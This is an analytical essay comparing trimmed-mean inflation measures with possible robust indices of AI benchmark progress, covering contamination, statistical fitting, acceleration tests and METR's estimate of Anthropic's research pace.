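In early 2021, much of the rise in US inflation came from used cars. O'Trakoun recounts how economists disagreed about whether to discount that contribution. Paul Krugman advised against worrying too much about used-car prices. Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, replied that if car prices hadn't risen, people with more money to spend would have spent it on something else, so total inflation might have been much the same. On that view, an extreme price rise can be where general inflationary pressure first appears.

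The increases then spread. A Federal Reserve speech in November (BIS, 2021) described higher prices for energy, food, goods, services and housing. PCE inflation reached 7.1% in June 2022.

Headline and core PCE inflation both passed 3% in April 2021, but the Dallas Fed's trimmed mean did not until November. The distribution of price changes had become positively skewed, but the measure still trimmed more from the top than from the bottom. The same thing happened in 1974. But a shift towards positive skew doesn't always come before a surge in inflation. One of the sharpest shifts was in 2012, and inflation stayed near 2% afterwards.

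In October 2021, the Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller showed how discarding outliers can mislead even when each one is temporary (Waller 2021, *The Economic Outlook and a Cautionary Tale on "Idiosyncratic" Price Changes*). His example has three equally weighted goods. Each year, the price of one rises by 5% and the prices of the other two rise by 2%, and the goods take turns having the larger increase. Inflation is 3% every year, but a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest changes gives 2%, so an analyst using it would wrongly conclude that inflation was on target.

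Rupert accepts the example but replies that uneven cuts would fix it. For instance, cutting 20% from the bottom and 10% from the top gives exactly 3%. This works if the skew is stable enough to measure in advance. The Dallas Fed had made such an adjustment, which is why the trimmed mean fell so far behind when the skew changed.

Rupert also tested whether the price changes that a trimmed mean discards usually give early warning of changes in the trend. In 172 months of CPI data, the gap between headline inflation and the trimmed mean did not predict the trend's next move. This is a fair argument against treating every outlier as a signal. But those months include only one large surge in inflation, so the test could easily miss a warning that matters only at rare turning points.

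### The 2026 debate at the Federal Reserve

In April 2026 Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, told senators that the usual inflation data were "quite imperfect" and that he preferred "trimmed averages". He wanted to know the underlying rate, without one-off changes caused by geopolitics or the price of beef. The choice of measure mattered because PCE inflation over the 12 months to February was 3.0% without food and energy but only 2.3% on the Dallas Fed's trimmed mean, much closer to the Fed's target.

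Supporters of the trimmed mean could point to its long record. It is also more closely related to unemployment than core PCE is, and so to the part of inflation that interest rates can influence. And there was good reason to discount some of the price rises. Goods other than food and energy accounted for 0.6 points of the 0.7-point increase in the gap between headline inflation and the trimmed mean since December 2024, which fits the effect of new import tariffs. If tariffs raise prices only once, their effect should drop out of inflation within about a year.

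Critics questioned both Warsh's timing and the measure he preferred. The research group Employ America called his change of preference "awfully convenient", since the trimmed mean was among the lowest readings available. Atkinson, Dolmas and Zarutskie of the Dallas Fed warned in April that the skew had risen again to about zero. They found that in past periods of positive skew, headline inflation had tended to move towards core PCE rather than the trimmed mean. The Miami Herald reported in May that the Dallas Fed nevertheless had no plans to change its method. Brookings was concerned about credibility, because switching to a lower measure after five years of above-target inflation could look like an attempt to make the target easier to meet.

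By July, Waller thought the increases were too broad to dismiss. In *Monetary Policy at a Crossroads*, Waller (2026) noted that core PCE inflation had risen from 3.0% in December to 3.4% in May, and that nearly 70% of core service categories had inflation above 3%. Core inflation was also an imperfect guide, because a coming change of method that Waller mentioned would lower it by up to a few tenths of a point. The gap between trimmed and core inflation also depended on the index. Over the year to March, the Cleveland Fed's evenly trimmed CPI rose by 2.64% and the CPI without food and energy by 2.60%, so trimming does not always produce a gap as large as the one in the PCE data.

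In August, the Dallas Fed economists Atkinson, Dolmas and Zarutskie tried a compromise in *Alternative Trimmed Mean PCE inflation measure better tracked price surge*. They chose new cuts using data from 1967 to 2009, which added the inflation of the early 1970s. The best cuts were lighter and almost even, at 19% from the bottom and 20% from the top. The new version would have picked up the 2021 surge much sooner than the original, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original's failure in 2021 prompted them to look for an alternative. The improvement was negligible in data from after 2009, which they had not used to choose the cuts. The new version's monthly error there was 0.068 points, compared with 0.070 for the original.

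For the 12 months to June 2026, the original trimmed mean was 2.2%, the new one 2.6% and core PCE inflation around 3.5%. Atkinson and colleagues recommended giving more weight to the new version while the skew remained high, but did not conclude that it was better in general. Warsh's preference is under formal review. *Trimmed Mean as a Core Inflation Measure* (Cloud Y, 2026) asks why the Federal Reserve needs task forces to evaluate trimmed measures when Canada's central bank already has experience with them.

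## A core or trimmed measure for AI benchmarks

A trimmed measure of AI progress would sort benchmarks by their gains, discard the largest and smallest, and average the rest, as trimmed inflation measures do with price changes across categories of spending. No published index of capability growth appears to do this, so the approach has no track record in AI.

### From scores to gains

The basic component is one benchmark's gain between two dates. If the leading model at the first date scored *p*₀ and the leading model at the second date scored *p*₁ on the same test,

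gain = ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀))

The same two models should take every test. Using the best score by any model on each benchmark would combine the strengths of several models into a leading model that doesn't exist.

As an illustration, suppose eight benchmarks show these invented gains:

−0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 2.5

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 |
| Trimmed mean (one value cut from each end) | 0.40 |
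| Median | 0.40 |

A gain of 0.4 takes a score from 50% to about 60%, and a gain of 2.5 takes it from 50% to about 92%. The single benchmark with the 2.5 gain makes the mean one and a half times as large as the other two measures.

An extreme gain may only reflect a steep benchmark, where a small improvement in capability raises the score a lot. Dividing each gain by the benchmark's slope corrects for this and gives the gain in implied capability. On the ECI scale, a gain of 0.4 on a test with a slope of 0.08 implies 5 points of capability, while a gain of 2.5 on a test with a slope of 0.21 implies 12. The correction reduces the ratio between the two gains from about six to 2.4. However, the slopes are estimated from the same scores, so if a leak raises only the strongest models' scores on a benchmark, its estimated slope will be too steep and the correction will make its gain look more ordinary.

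### Two explanations for the largest gain

The gain of 2.5 could come from leaked questions. If the new model's true score were 60%, it would need to have memorised about 81% of the questions to score 92%. On a harder test, less memorisation could produce the same gain. For example, a rise from 10% to 57% is also a gain of 2.5. If the true score had risen only to 14%, a gain of 0.4, memorising half the questions would explain the rest.

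It could also be a real advance that appeared first in one field. From GPT-4o to o1-mini in 2024, the gain was 2.6 on the competition problems in OTIS Mock AIME, while scores on the harder FrontierMath rose clearly only with later models. A trimmed index would probably have discarded the OTIS gain, which was the first sign of the abilities of reasoning models.

Trimming can't show which explanation is right, because the eight gains are the same in both cases. If the questions leaked, the best estimate is the mean of the other seven gains, 0.33. If the advance was real, average progress on these tests was 0.60. The trimmed mean of 0.40 matches neither, partly because trimming also drops the −0.1, which nobody had a reason to doubt. It is a compromise for analysts who don't know whether the questions leaked.

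Other evidence can separate them:

| Evidence | If the questions leaked | If the advance is real |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind and difficulty | The score falls back | The score holds |
| Other tests in the same field | Little unusual change | Large gains on several |
| Later models on other tests | No particular pattern | The gains may spread |

Results from other developers' models help less, since several companies may have trained on the same leaked material.

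Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested one way to gather the first kind of evidence. They measured the gap between each model's scores on original and reworded questions, then subtracted the same gap for an uncontaminated model. The subtraction was essential because rewording could make the questions harder for all models. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions.

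The corrected gap averaged 18.7 points for models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and was close to zero for models trained only on legitimate practice material. The method missed models that had trained on the reworded questions, but comparing those models' scores with their scores on newly written questions revealed a 33-point gap.

Large leaks that favoured one model over others were rare among 47 public models. Only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs showed one under both the reworded and the new questions. Analysts therefore shouldn't presume that an extreme gain comes from a leak. However, these models came from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and the four benchmarks were old too, so the rate could differ at today's frontier.

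### Where the inflation analogy fails

Petrol prices often rise and then fall back, so discarding a spike usually removes a temporary change. Benchmark gains mostly accumulate, because new models tend to keep their predecessors' skills. Suppose one of eight benchmarks gains 2.5 each quarter, a different one each time, while the other seven gain 0.4. After eight quarters, every benchmark has gained 5.3. An index that trims the outlier each quarter and adds up the results rises by only 3.2, about 40% less.

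Measuring gains over the whole two years would solve this, since all eight gains would then be equal. But a gain of 5.3 takes a score from about 7% to 93%, and few benchmarks stay useful over such a wide range. Price statisticians can choose a longer period more freely because prices have no ceiling.

Saturated benchmarks also lower the median and the trimmed mean. Adding four benchmarks with zero gains to the original eight reduces the median from 0.40 to 0.25 and the trimmed mean to 0.24, although the models haven't changed. US inflation data had a similar problem before 1970, when up to a fifth of the consumption categories did not get regular price updates. These included the category with the largest weight, the estimated rent of owner-occupied homes. Ocampo and colleagues found that this affected the level of median inflation, and they started most of their analysis in 1970.

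An index could include only benchmarks on which the older model scored between, say, 10% and 90%. The rule shouldn't apply to the newer model's score, because that would remove the largest gains, such as the rise from 50% to 92% in the example. The median has an advantage when a model reaches the ceiling and its score gives only a minimum for the gain, because the median doesn't depend on the exact size of a gain that is clearly above the middle.

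The Dallas Fed sets how much to trim as a percentage of household spending, but benchmarks have no spending weights. If they are weighted equally, what counts as extreme depends on how many tests researchers happen to write in each field. If three of eight benchmarks test mathematics and all three gain 2.5, cutting one value from each end leaves two of those gains in, whereas the same gain would be cut if only one benchmark tested mathematics. Taking the median within each field and then averaging the medians would reduce this problem, though someone would still have to define the fields and choose their weights.

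Price collectors visit shops on a regular schedule, but model releases are irregular. In Zhu's quality-adjusted index of AI prices, February and September 2025 accounted for half of the change over 18 months. The September fall vanished when Zhu refitted the index without that month's new models, and starting the series one month later lowered the estimated annual fall from 40% to 35%. A monthly trimmed index of capability would likewise consist mostly of zeros and jumps, so the index would need longer fixed intervals, perhaps six months or a year.

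Errors are also correlated within a developer's results. Trimming limits the effect of a few unusual benchmarks, but it can't remove a bias that affects most of them. If a company's new testing software adds 0.3 to all eight gains, the trimmed mean and the median both rise from 0.40 to 0.70. In Zhu's data, developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models, compared with 19% on the rest.

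Even where the analogy holds, AI researchers have far less data. The Dallas Fed trims 177 categories every month, whereas the models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* averaged about seven scores each. Cutting the highest and lowest of seven scores discards more than a quarter of them, which is worthwhile only if extreme errors are common. If errors follow a bell curve, the median of many gains has a variance about 57% larger than the mean's. Ho and colleagues ran four tests of whether the errors in their fit followed a bell curve, but the results were inconclusive, with one consistent with a bell curve and three rejecting it.

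### Robust averages already in use

Researchers in reinforcement learning often use a trimmed mean to compare algorithms across many tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean in 2021 because a few outlying tasks can dominate an ordinary mean and the median does not reflect how large the differences are. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For the eight invented gains, it is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5)/4 = 0.40.

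According to *KernelGenBench* (2026), a test of how well AI writes efficient low-level code, the interquartile mean is now common in reinforcement learning benchmarks such as Atari 100k. These benchmarks use it to summarise an algorithm's performance, not to measure how quickly the field is improving.

*Robust LLM Benchmark Aggregation* divides each language model's rank on a leaderboard by the number of models there, takes the median of these percentiles across leaderboards, and groups models with similar results into tiers. This can help someone choose a model, but it can't measure growth, because all the ranks would stay the same if every model improved equally.

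A median may be harder for developers to manipulate than a trimmed mean. In the original example, if the benchmark with a gain of 0.2 also leaked and showed a gain of 2.5, the trimmed mean would rise from 0.40 to 0.78, while the median would rise only to 0.45.

However, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, found no consistent advantage for the median. They calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model at the top of the ranking, assuming that the model would then score 100% on those tasks and stay the same on the others. For the typical model, the results were:

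| Way of combining scores | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 54% |
| Median | 40% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

The median was harder to manipulate than the mean on MMLU but slightly easier on BIG-Bench Hard. A model can top a median ranking with good scores on only about half the tasks. The mean win rate is the share of models that a model equals or beats on a task, averaged across tasks. It was the hardest to manipulate, but like the median of ranks, it depends on which other models are compared and has no unit for measuring growth.

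### Excluding suspect benchmarks by rule

An analyst with evidence that a particular benchmark is unreliable can exclude it instead of trimming extreme results. In the example, excluding a test with proven leaks gives 0.33. Analysts should publish the exclusion rule before they calculate the trend, as with rules for retiring benchmarks.

The selection principles in Epoch AI's *FAQ* favour benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These are reasonable aims, but two people could apply them differently. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more mechanical assessment, based partly on how clearly a benchmark separates models and how much room for improvement remains. Room for improvement suits a trend index if it is measured from the older model's score. Separation between models is a riskier criterion because, like the signal-to-noise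 ratio, it tends to favour benchmarks with large recent gains.

Rules based on contamination are hard to apply to old benchmarks. The plan for the AI price index was to compare models released before and after each benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten linking benchmarks were older than nearly every model, which made this impossible. A fallback test grouped models by release year and flagged six of the nine benchmarks it could assess. But models from different years differ in many ways besides their exposure to the questions.

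Xiao and Cheng found that this kind of grouping could give contradictory results. On GSM8K, models that could have seen the questions had an estimated advantage when every question counted equally, but a disadvantage when more precisely measured questions counted more. The few models older than the test were also much weaker, which made the comparison unfair. A defensible exclusion rule should therefore require evidence such as lower scores on matched new questions, not just an unusual pattern over time.

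### Robust fits and noise weights

Trimming either keeps a gain or drops it. A robust statistical fit instead gives it less weight the further it is from the others. One common method replaces the bell curve with Student's *t* distribution, which allows for more extreme errors. The weight of a gain is then proportional to

(*ν* + 1)/(*ν* + (*r*/*s*)²)

Here *r* is the gain's distance from the estimated centre, *s* is the typical spread, and *ν* sets how common extreme errors are. With *ν* = 4 and *s* = 0.2, the estimate for the eight invented gains is 0.37. The gain of 2.5 gets about 3% of the weight of a gain at the centre, and the gain of −0.1 gets about 40%.

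The same idea works inside item response theory, where each test's slope and difficulty can be taken into account before a score is classed as unusual. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) describes a Bayesian version by Öztürk and Karabatsos. It estimates whether each response is an outlier together with the properties of the questions, and reduces the outliers' influence without deleting them. An AI index could do this for each model's score on each benchmark, so one suspicious score would not discredit the benchmark's other results.

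The ECI's noise weights, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, apply to whole benchmarks instead of single scores. A benchmark that was reliable until it leaked just before the latest model release may therefore keep most of its weight.

Noise levels are also hard to estimate from few scores. If only two models have taken a test, some difficulty and slope will fit both scores exactly. The test then appears to have no noise and gets far too much weight. When Zhu tried to estimate a separate noise level for each benchmark, the estimates collapsed on tests with few scores, so the final version used one level for all benchmarks. The ECI limits this problem by pulling estimates towards typical values.

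All these methods treat disagreement with other benchmarks as a sign of error. A robust fit in late 2024 could have down-weighted o1-mini's mathematics scores, just as trimming would have.

### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

Recalculating an index without each benchmark in turn shows how much it depends on any one of them. For the invented gains, the mean ranges from 0.33 without the largest gain to 0.70 without the smallest, while the trimmed mean ranges only from 0.36 to 0.44. This confirms that the trimmed mean is more stable, but it can still be wrong. The check can also miss a leak shared by related benchmarks, because removing one leaves the others in place. Removing all the benchmarks in a field, or all of one developer's reported scores, would be a stricter check.

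Analysts can also test whether the remaining benchmarks predict the one they left out. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this with 96 model configurations scored on all twelve chosen benchmarks. A simple average of the other eleven explained 77% of the variation in scores on four tests of paid work and multi-step tool use. Three factors, used in place of the average, explained 81%. But the average predicted better than several factors when Zhu used methods based on decision trees.

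If a benchmark's scores fit this kind of prediction for years and then suddenly rise above it, an analyst has good reason to investigate. But the method learned how the left-out test related to the others from models of all dates in the same July 2026 snapshot, so its success doesn't show that an index could have predicted the scores of models that didn't exist yet.

### A test using only past data

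A fair comparison of these measures would give each one only the information available at the time. It could work as follows:

1. Choose a series of past dates, such as the end of each quarter, and collect only the scores published by then.
2. Calculate the gain between two leading models with each measure, using cuts, exclusion rules and weights fixed in advance.
3. Run the same two models on benchmarks published later, whose questions neither model could have seen.
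4. Compare each measure's estimate with the gain on the later benchmarks, in units of implied capability.
5. Repeat for every date and report the average error, the typical size of the errors, and the results in each field.

If the invented gains came from one such date and later tests showed a gain of 0.55, the ordinary mean of 0.60 would be off by 0.05 and the trimmed mean of 0.40 by 0.15. If later tests showed 0.35, the errors would be 0.25 and 0.05. A single date would mostly show whether that particular outlier was real, so the comparison needs many dates, including some when a new kind of model appeared.

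Step 3 tests whether a measure describes progress that has already happened. A separate test should check whether it predicts how much the next generation of models will improve. Inflation measures were much worse at predicting inflation than at describing it, and the same could be true of measures of AI progress.

Analysts must also choose how to average the gains on the later benchmarks. A median would favour measures that ignore outliers, while a mean would favour those that include real advances in a few fields. Since the later questions were unseen, the mean is probably the better default, as long as the tests cover a fixed mix of fields. Otherwise, new benchmarks that concentrate on the latest models' strengths would make the measures with the highest estimates look most accurate.

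The first step is difficult because Epoch AI refits the ECI as new results arrive, so today's database can't show what an analyst would have calculated two years ago. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, preserved a copy of the ECI from April 2026 and the benchmark scores used to calculate it. That copy provides one starting date, and saving copies regularly would provide more.

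*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) ran a related test of several ways to estimate the capabilities of models released six months later. It covered science and mathematics from early 2024, but coding and cybersecurity only from late 2025, because too few earlier models had been tested in those fields. Accuracy varied between fields and periods. Every method except judging models in pairs became less accurate the further the new models surpassed the strongest older one. A core measure could therefore perform well in quiet periods and fail when progress speeds up, as the Dallas Fed's trimmed mean did when inflation surged in 2021.

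## Estimating the trend and testing for acceleration

The simplest estimate of the pace of progress is the slope of a straight line through an index's frontier. If *y* is the index value and *t* is the date in years, least squares fits the line *y* = *a* + *bt* with the slope

*b* = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*)/Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

where *t̄* and *ȳ* are the average date and the average value. In the ECI data that Epoch AI analysed in September 2026, 13 reasoning models had set records, from o1-mini at 136.6 in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026. Dividing the total gain by the time between them gives 14.9 points a year, but this depends entirely on two scores. The least-squares line through all 13 records rises by 14.2 points a year. The records are typically about 1.2 points from the line, so the slope has a standard error of about 0.6.

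That standard error reflects only the scatter around one fitted line. Including different models or fitting a different curve can change the estimate by more than the standard error.

### Which models to count

For its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI prepared each data series in four ways:

- **Record-setting models:** only models that beat every earlier one.
- **Named releases:** the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
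- **Daily best:** the highest score so far, repeated for every day until a new record.
- **Interpolated best:** a straight line from each record to the next, read off daily.

GPT-5 Pro set a record of 150.3 on 7 October 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 on 18 November. For 1 November, the daily best is 150.3 and the interpolated best is 151.9. Interpolation stops frequent small releases from looking like faster progress, but it uses Gemini 3 Pro's score, which nobody knew on 1 November.

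Using daily values also turns 13 records into 636 data points without adding information. An analyst who treated these points as independent would get a standard error about seven times too small.

Record-setting models have a different problem, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a group of models all have the same capability, and measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will exceed the true capability by these amounts on average:

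| Number of models | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 80 | 4.9 points |

Going from 5 models to 20 raises the expected record by 1.4 points even without any progress. If that increase happened within a year, the record's rise would overstate a true pace of 14 points a year by a tenth and a pace of 6 points a year by almost a quarter.

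Better measurement has the opposite effect. GPT-4's 90% interval on the ECI is about 9 points wide, while Gemini 3 Pro's is about 4. If all the uncertainty were independent between models, the highest score among five equally capable models would be about 3.3 points too high at GPT-4's level of precision and 1.3 points too high at Gemini 3 Pro's. Early records would then be more inflated than recent ones, and the trend would be too flat. Using named releases avoids most of this selection, though someone has to decide which releases count as main ones.

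### Curves that agree on the past

A straight line can't show acceleration, so analysts compare it with curves that can. Suppose an index stands at 130, 136 and 150 in years 0, 1 and 2. Here is what several curves predict for year 3:

| Curve | Formula | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | *a* + *bt* | 159 |
| Two joined lines, with a bend at year 1 | *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − 1) | 164 |
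| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | 167 |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | 172 |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | 183 |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | 220 |

All six curves except the single straight line pass exactly through the three known values. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity half a year after year 3. Epoch AI tried these six kinds of curve, plus a power law and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

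More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, partly because they also fit the noise. Two common scores penalise them for each extra parameter:

AIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + 2*k*

BIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of observations, *k* is the number of parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the data and the curve. Lower AIC and BIC scores are better. Epoch AI's analysis of ECI data from December 2021 to December 2025 used 17 records. A straight line scored 48.8 on AIC and 50.4 on BIC, while two joined lines scored 43.6 and 47.0. The bend reduced the squared error by about 42%, enough to outweigh the penalty for two more parameters.

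Another approach is to test how well each curve predicts data it hasn't seen. In expanding-window cross-validation, the analyst fits every curve to the early data, predicts the later data, adds one observation to the early data and repeats. The September ECI data can illustrate one step. A line through the 11 reasoning records up to March 2026 and a line through all records since GPT-4 make these predictions for the next two:

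| | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 161.7 | 162.5 | |
| Line through reasoning models | 159.4 | 161.1 | 1.9 |
| Line through all models | 158.5 | 160.2 | 2.8 |

The reasoning line is more accurate, but by less than a point, and both lines predict scores that are too low. A single window is weak evidence, so the method averages over many. A completely fair test would also use the scores as they stood at each date, but the scores here were refitted later.

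### Bends found by searching

To find the date of a bend in the trend, Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one that gave the smallest squared error, which was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

Searching many dates for a bend in the trend gives noise many chances to produce one. If an analyst tested 20 unrelated dates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Neighbouring dates give similar results, so the real risk is lower, but it is still well above 5%. AIC and BIC don't fully allow for this, because they count the date as one more parameter. A similar search in the simulations in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* produced false alarms 38% of the time.

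An analyst can correct for the search by generating many artificial series with no bend, searching each one in the same way, and counting how often the best bend looks as convincing as the best bend in the real data. Epoch AI instead resampled its 17 records 2,000 times. The joined lines beat the single line on AIC in 90% of the resamples and on BIC in about 80%. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one or two models. But any accidental bend in the original records carries over into the resamples, so these percentages are not the probability that progress accelerated.

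Choosing the date from an outside event, such as the release of the first reasoning models, avoids searching the scores for one. But this works only if the analyst would have chosen the same event without seeing the scores. The best protection is to fix the date and the two slopes, then test them on models released later.

### Letting the pace drift

A single breakpoint assumes that the pace was constant, changed on one day and was constant again. A state-space model lets it change gradually and treats measurement error separately:

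- observed score = true level + measurement error
- true level = previous level + pace + one-off jump
- pace = previous pace + change in pace

The model resembles the one economists use to find a shared trend in inflation. When a score is higher than expected, the model divides the excess among measurement error, a jump in capability and a faster pace of improvement, according to how variable each has usually been.

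The same gain may be weak or strong evidence of acceleration, depending on how precisely it was measured. Suppose past data suggest a pace of 10 points a year, with a standard deviation of 2, and the estimated gain from the newest models is 16 points over the past year. If that gain has a standard error of 4, it gets a weight of 2²/(2² + 4²) = 20%, and the estimated pace rises to 11.2. If the standard error is 1, the weight is 80% and the estimated pace rises to 14.8.

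Epoch AI doesn't make this distinction in its eight curves. Its least-squares fits weight every score equally, including early ones with very wide intervals. But fitting a state-space model would require estimating how much the pace usually varies, and a dozen or two records are too few for that, so the analyst's starting assumption would largely determine the result.

### Epoch AI's April 2026 study

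The study used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built for the purpose. One was a mathematics index that combined results on individual questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and the competition site MathArena. The other used WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted all eight curves to each measure in each of the four data formats, which made 128 fits.

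Epoch AI compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. The first windows ended between January 2024 and January 2025, depending on the measure, so that every curve had at least four or five points to start from. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months. It then checked how stable each ranking was by dropping one model, or a tenth of the daily values, and repeating the comparison. A curve counted among the best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns.

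Since 2023, three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration rather than a single straight-line trend. The best curve across the three was the pair of separate lines, in which reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted some of the measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line was best. The conclusions held in all four data formats.

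That consistency makes the timing of releases an unlikely explanation. But apart from any distortion of the kind Lewis suspects, two of the three measures share data, because the mathematics index and the ECI both include FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME. Cross-validation also can't remove the advantage of hindsight. Epoch AI chose its curve in 2026, when everyone knew how important reasoning models had become, and gave those models a separate line. A forecaster in August 2024 would have had no reason to include that line.

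### Fourteen points a year against six

In its September update, Epoch AI refitted the two lines with newer data and got rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. It counted every model up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as non-reasoning, with seven listed exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. It did not search for a date this time.

The bend in April 2024 came five months before the first reasoning model, and the 90% interval for its date, from March 2023 to August 2024, also ends too early. This doesn't necessarily rule out reasoning models as the cause, because the dates are early partly because the search required the two lines to meet. The September fit allows a jump, and its reasoning line starts about 4.7 points above the other. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A fit that can't jump has to start rising early to reach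 the higher level in time.

The September data suggest that some of the early acceleration was also real. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year apart, differ by only 0.3 points. Over the next year, the non-reasoning frontier rose by 11 points, from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Non-reasoning models were therefore speeding up too, which a single line with a slope of 6 does not show. Scores at both ends of that line are above it, and those in the middle of 2024 are below it. GPT-4's wide interval makes this uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with Epoch AI's caution that several changes in training happened within a few months.

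The estimated acceleration also depends on the starting date. The analysis that found the April bend began in December 2021, so it included the rapid rise to GPT-4, from about 109 to 126 in 15 months. The September analysis began with GPT-4, at the top of that rise. This helps explain why the earlier pace was 8.3 points a year in the first analysis and 6 in the second. A later pace of 14 points a year is 1.7 times the first figure and more than twice the second. Epoch AI advises caution about scores from before 2023, which rest on few benchmarks.

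The same search on METR's time horizons gave a different date, October 2024, after which growth was about 1.4 times as fast. The ECI analysis estimated a speed-up of 1.85 times, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1, so the two estimates are compatible in size. The dates probably differ because METR's tasks and the ECI's benchmarks measure different skills, and because neither frontier has enough models to date the change to within a few months.

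Epoch AI also published prediction intervals with the September fit. It calculated them by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the usual scatter of models around the line. The predicted score for late November 2026 was about 168.5, with a 90% interval from about 165 to 175. GPT-6 Astra scored 169, close to the line, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, near the top of the interval. Epoch AI had by then changed its estimation method, which moved scores by about a point. One high score can easily be noise, but this one is notable because it came from Anthropic, whose pace METR had been examining.

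### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether the company's progress had sped up and how much AI was contributing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and conducting about fifteen interviews.

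The measured part of the answer comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 until then:

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

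A ratio of 1.9 means that one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did at the earlier rate. The 95% interval describes the uncertainty within one analysis, while the second row shows how much the estimate varies between analyses. At the low end of that row, there is almost no acceleration. If METR chose October 2025 because the trend in scores changes there, the 95% interval is also somewhat too narrow. All these figures are for well-specified tasks with clear answers.

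METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Outsiders can't repeat that calculation, and even METR's later update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models.

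Including internal models gives a more current picture, but mixing completion dates with release dates can distort the trend. Suppose a company's models improve by 20 points in the year between two public releases. If the analyst dates the later model by its completion, two months before its release, the same 20 points appear to take ten months, and the estimated pace rises to 24 points a year. Dating every model the same way avoids this. Internal models also add more candidates for the record, which slightly increases the bias of a running maximum.

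### One jump or a faster pace?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, in April 2026, about halfway through METR's year. Anthropic had fitted a line to the AECI scores of its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1 point above the line.

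Perhaps Anthropic's progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same pace. A jump can look like a faster pace. If models keep improving by 13.6 points a year but jump by 5.8 points in the middle of the year, a separate straight line fitted to that year has a slope of about 22 points a year, or 1.6 times the true pace. A line forced to join the earlier trend at the start of the year has a slope of about 1.5 times the true pace. The jump alone could therefore produce much of METR's 1.9.

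To separate the two explanations, an analyst can fit both at once:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *J* × (1 after Mythos, 0 before) + *c* × (time since Mythos)

If there was only a jump, *c* is zero and later models improve at the old pace from a higher level. Testing this requires models released after Mythos, and the public data include few of them. Mowshowitz accepts that one could argue for a single jump with no change of pace from the public models alone, but argues that the internal models rule it out.

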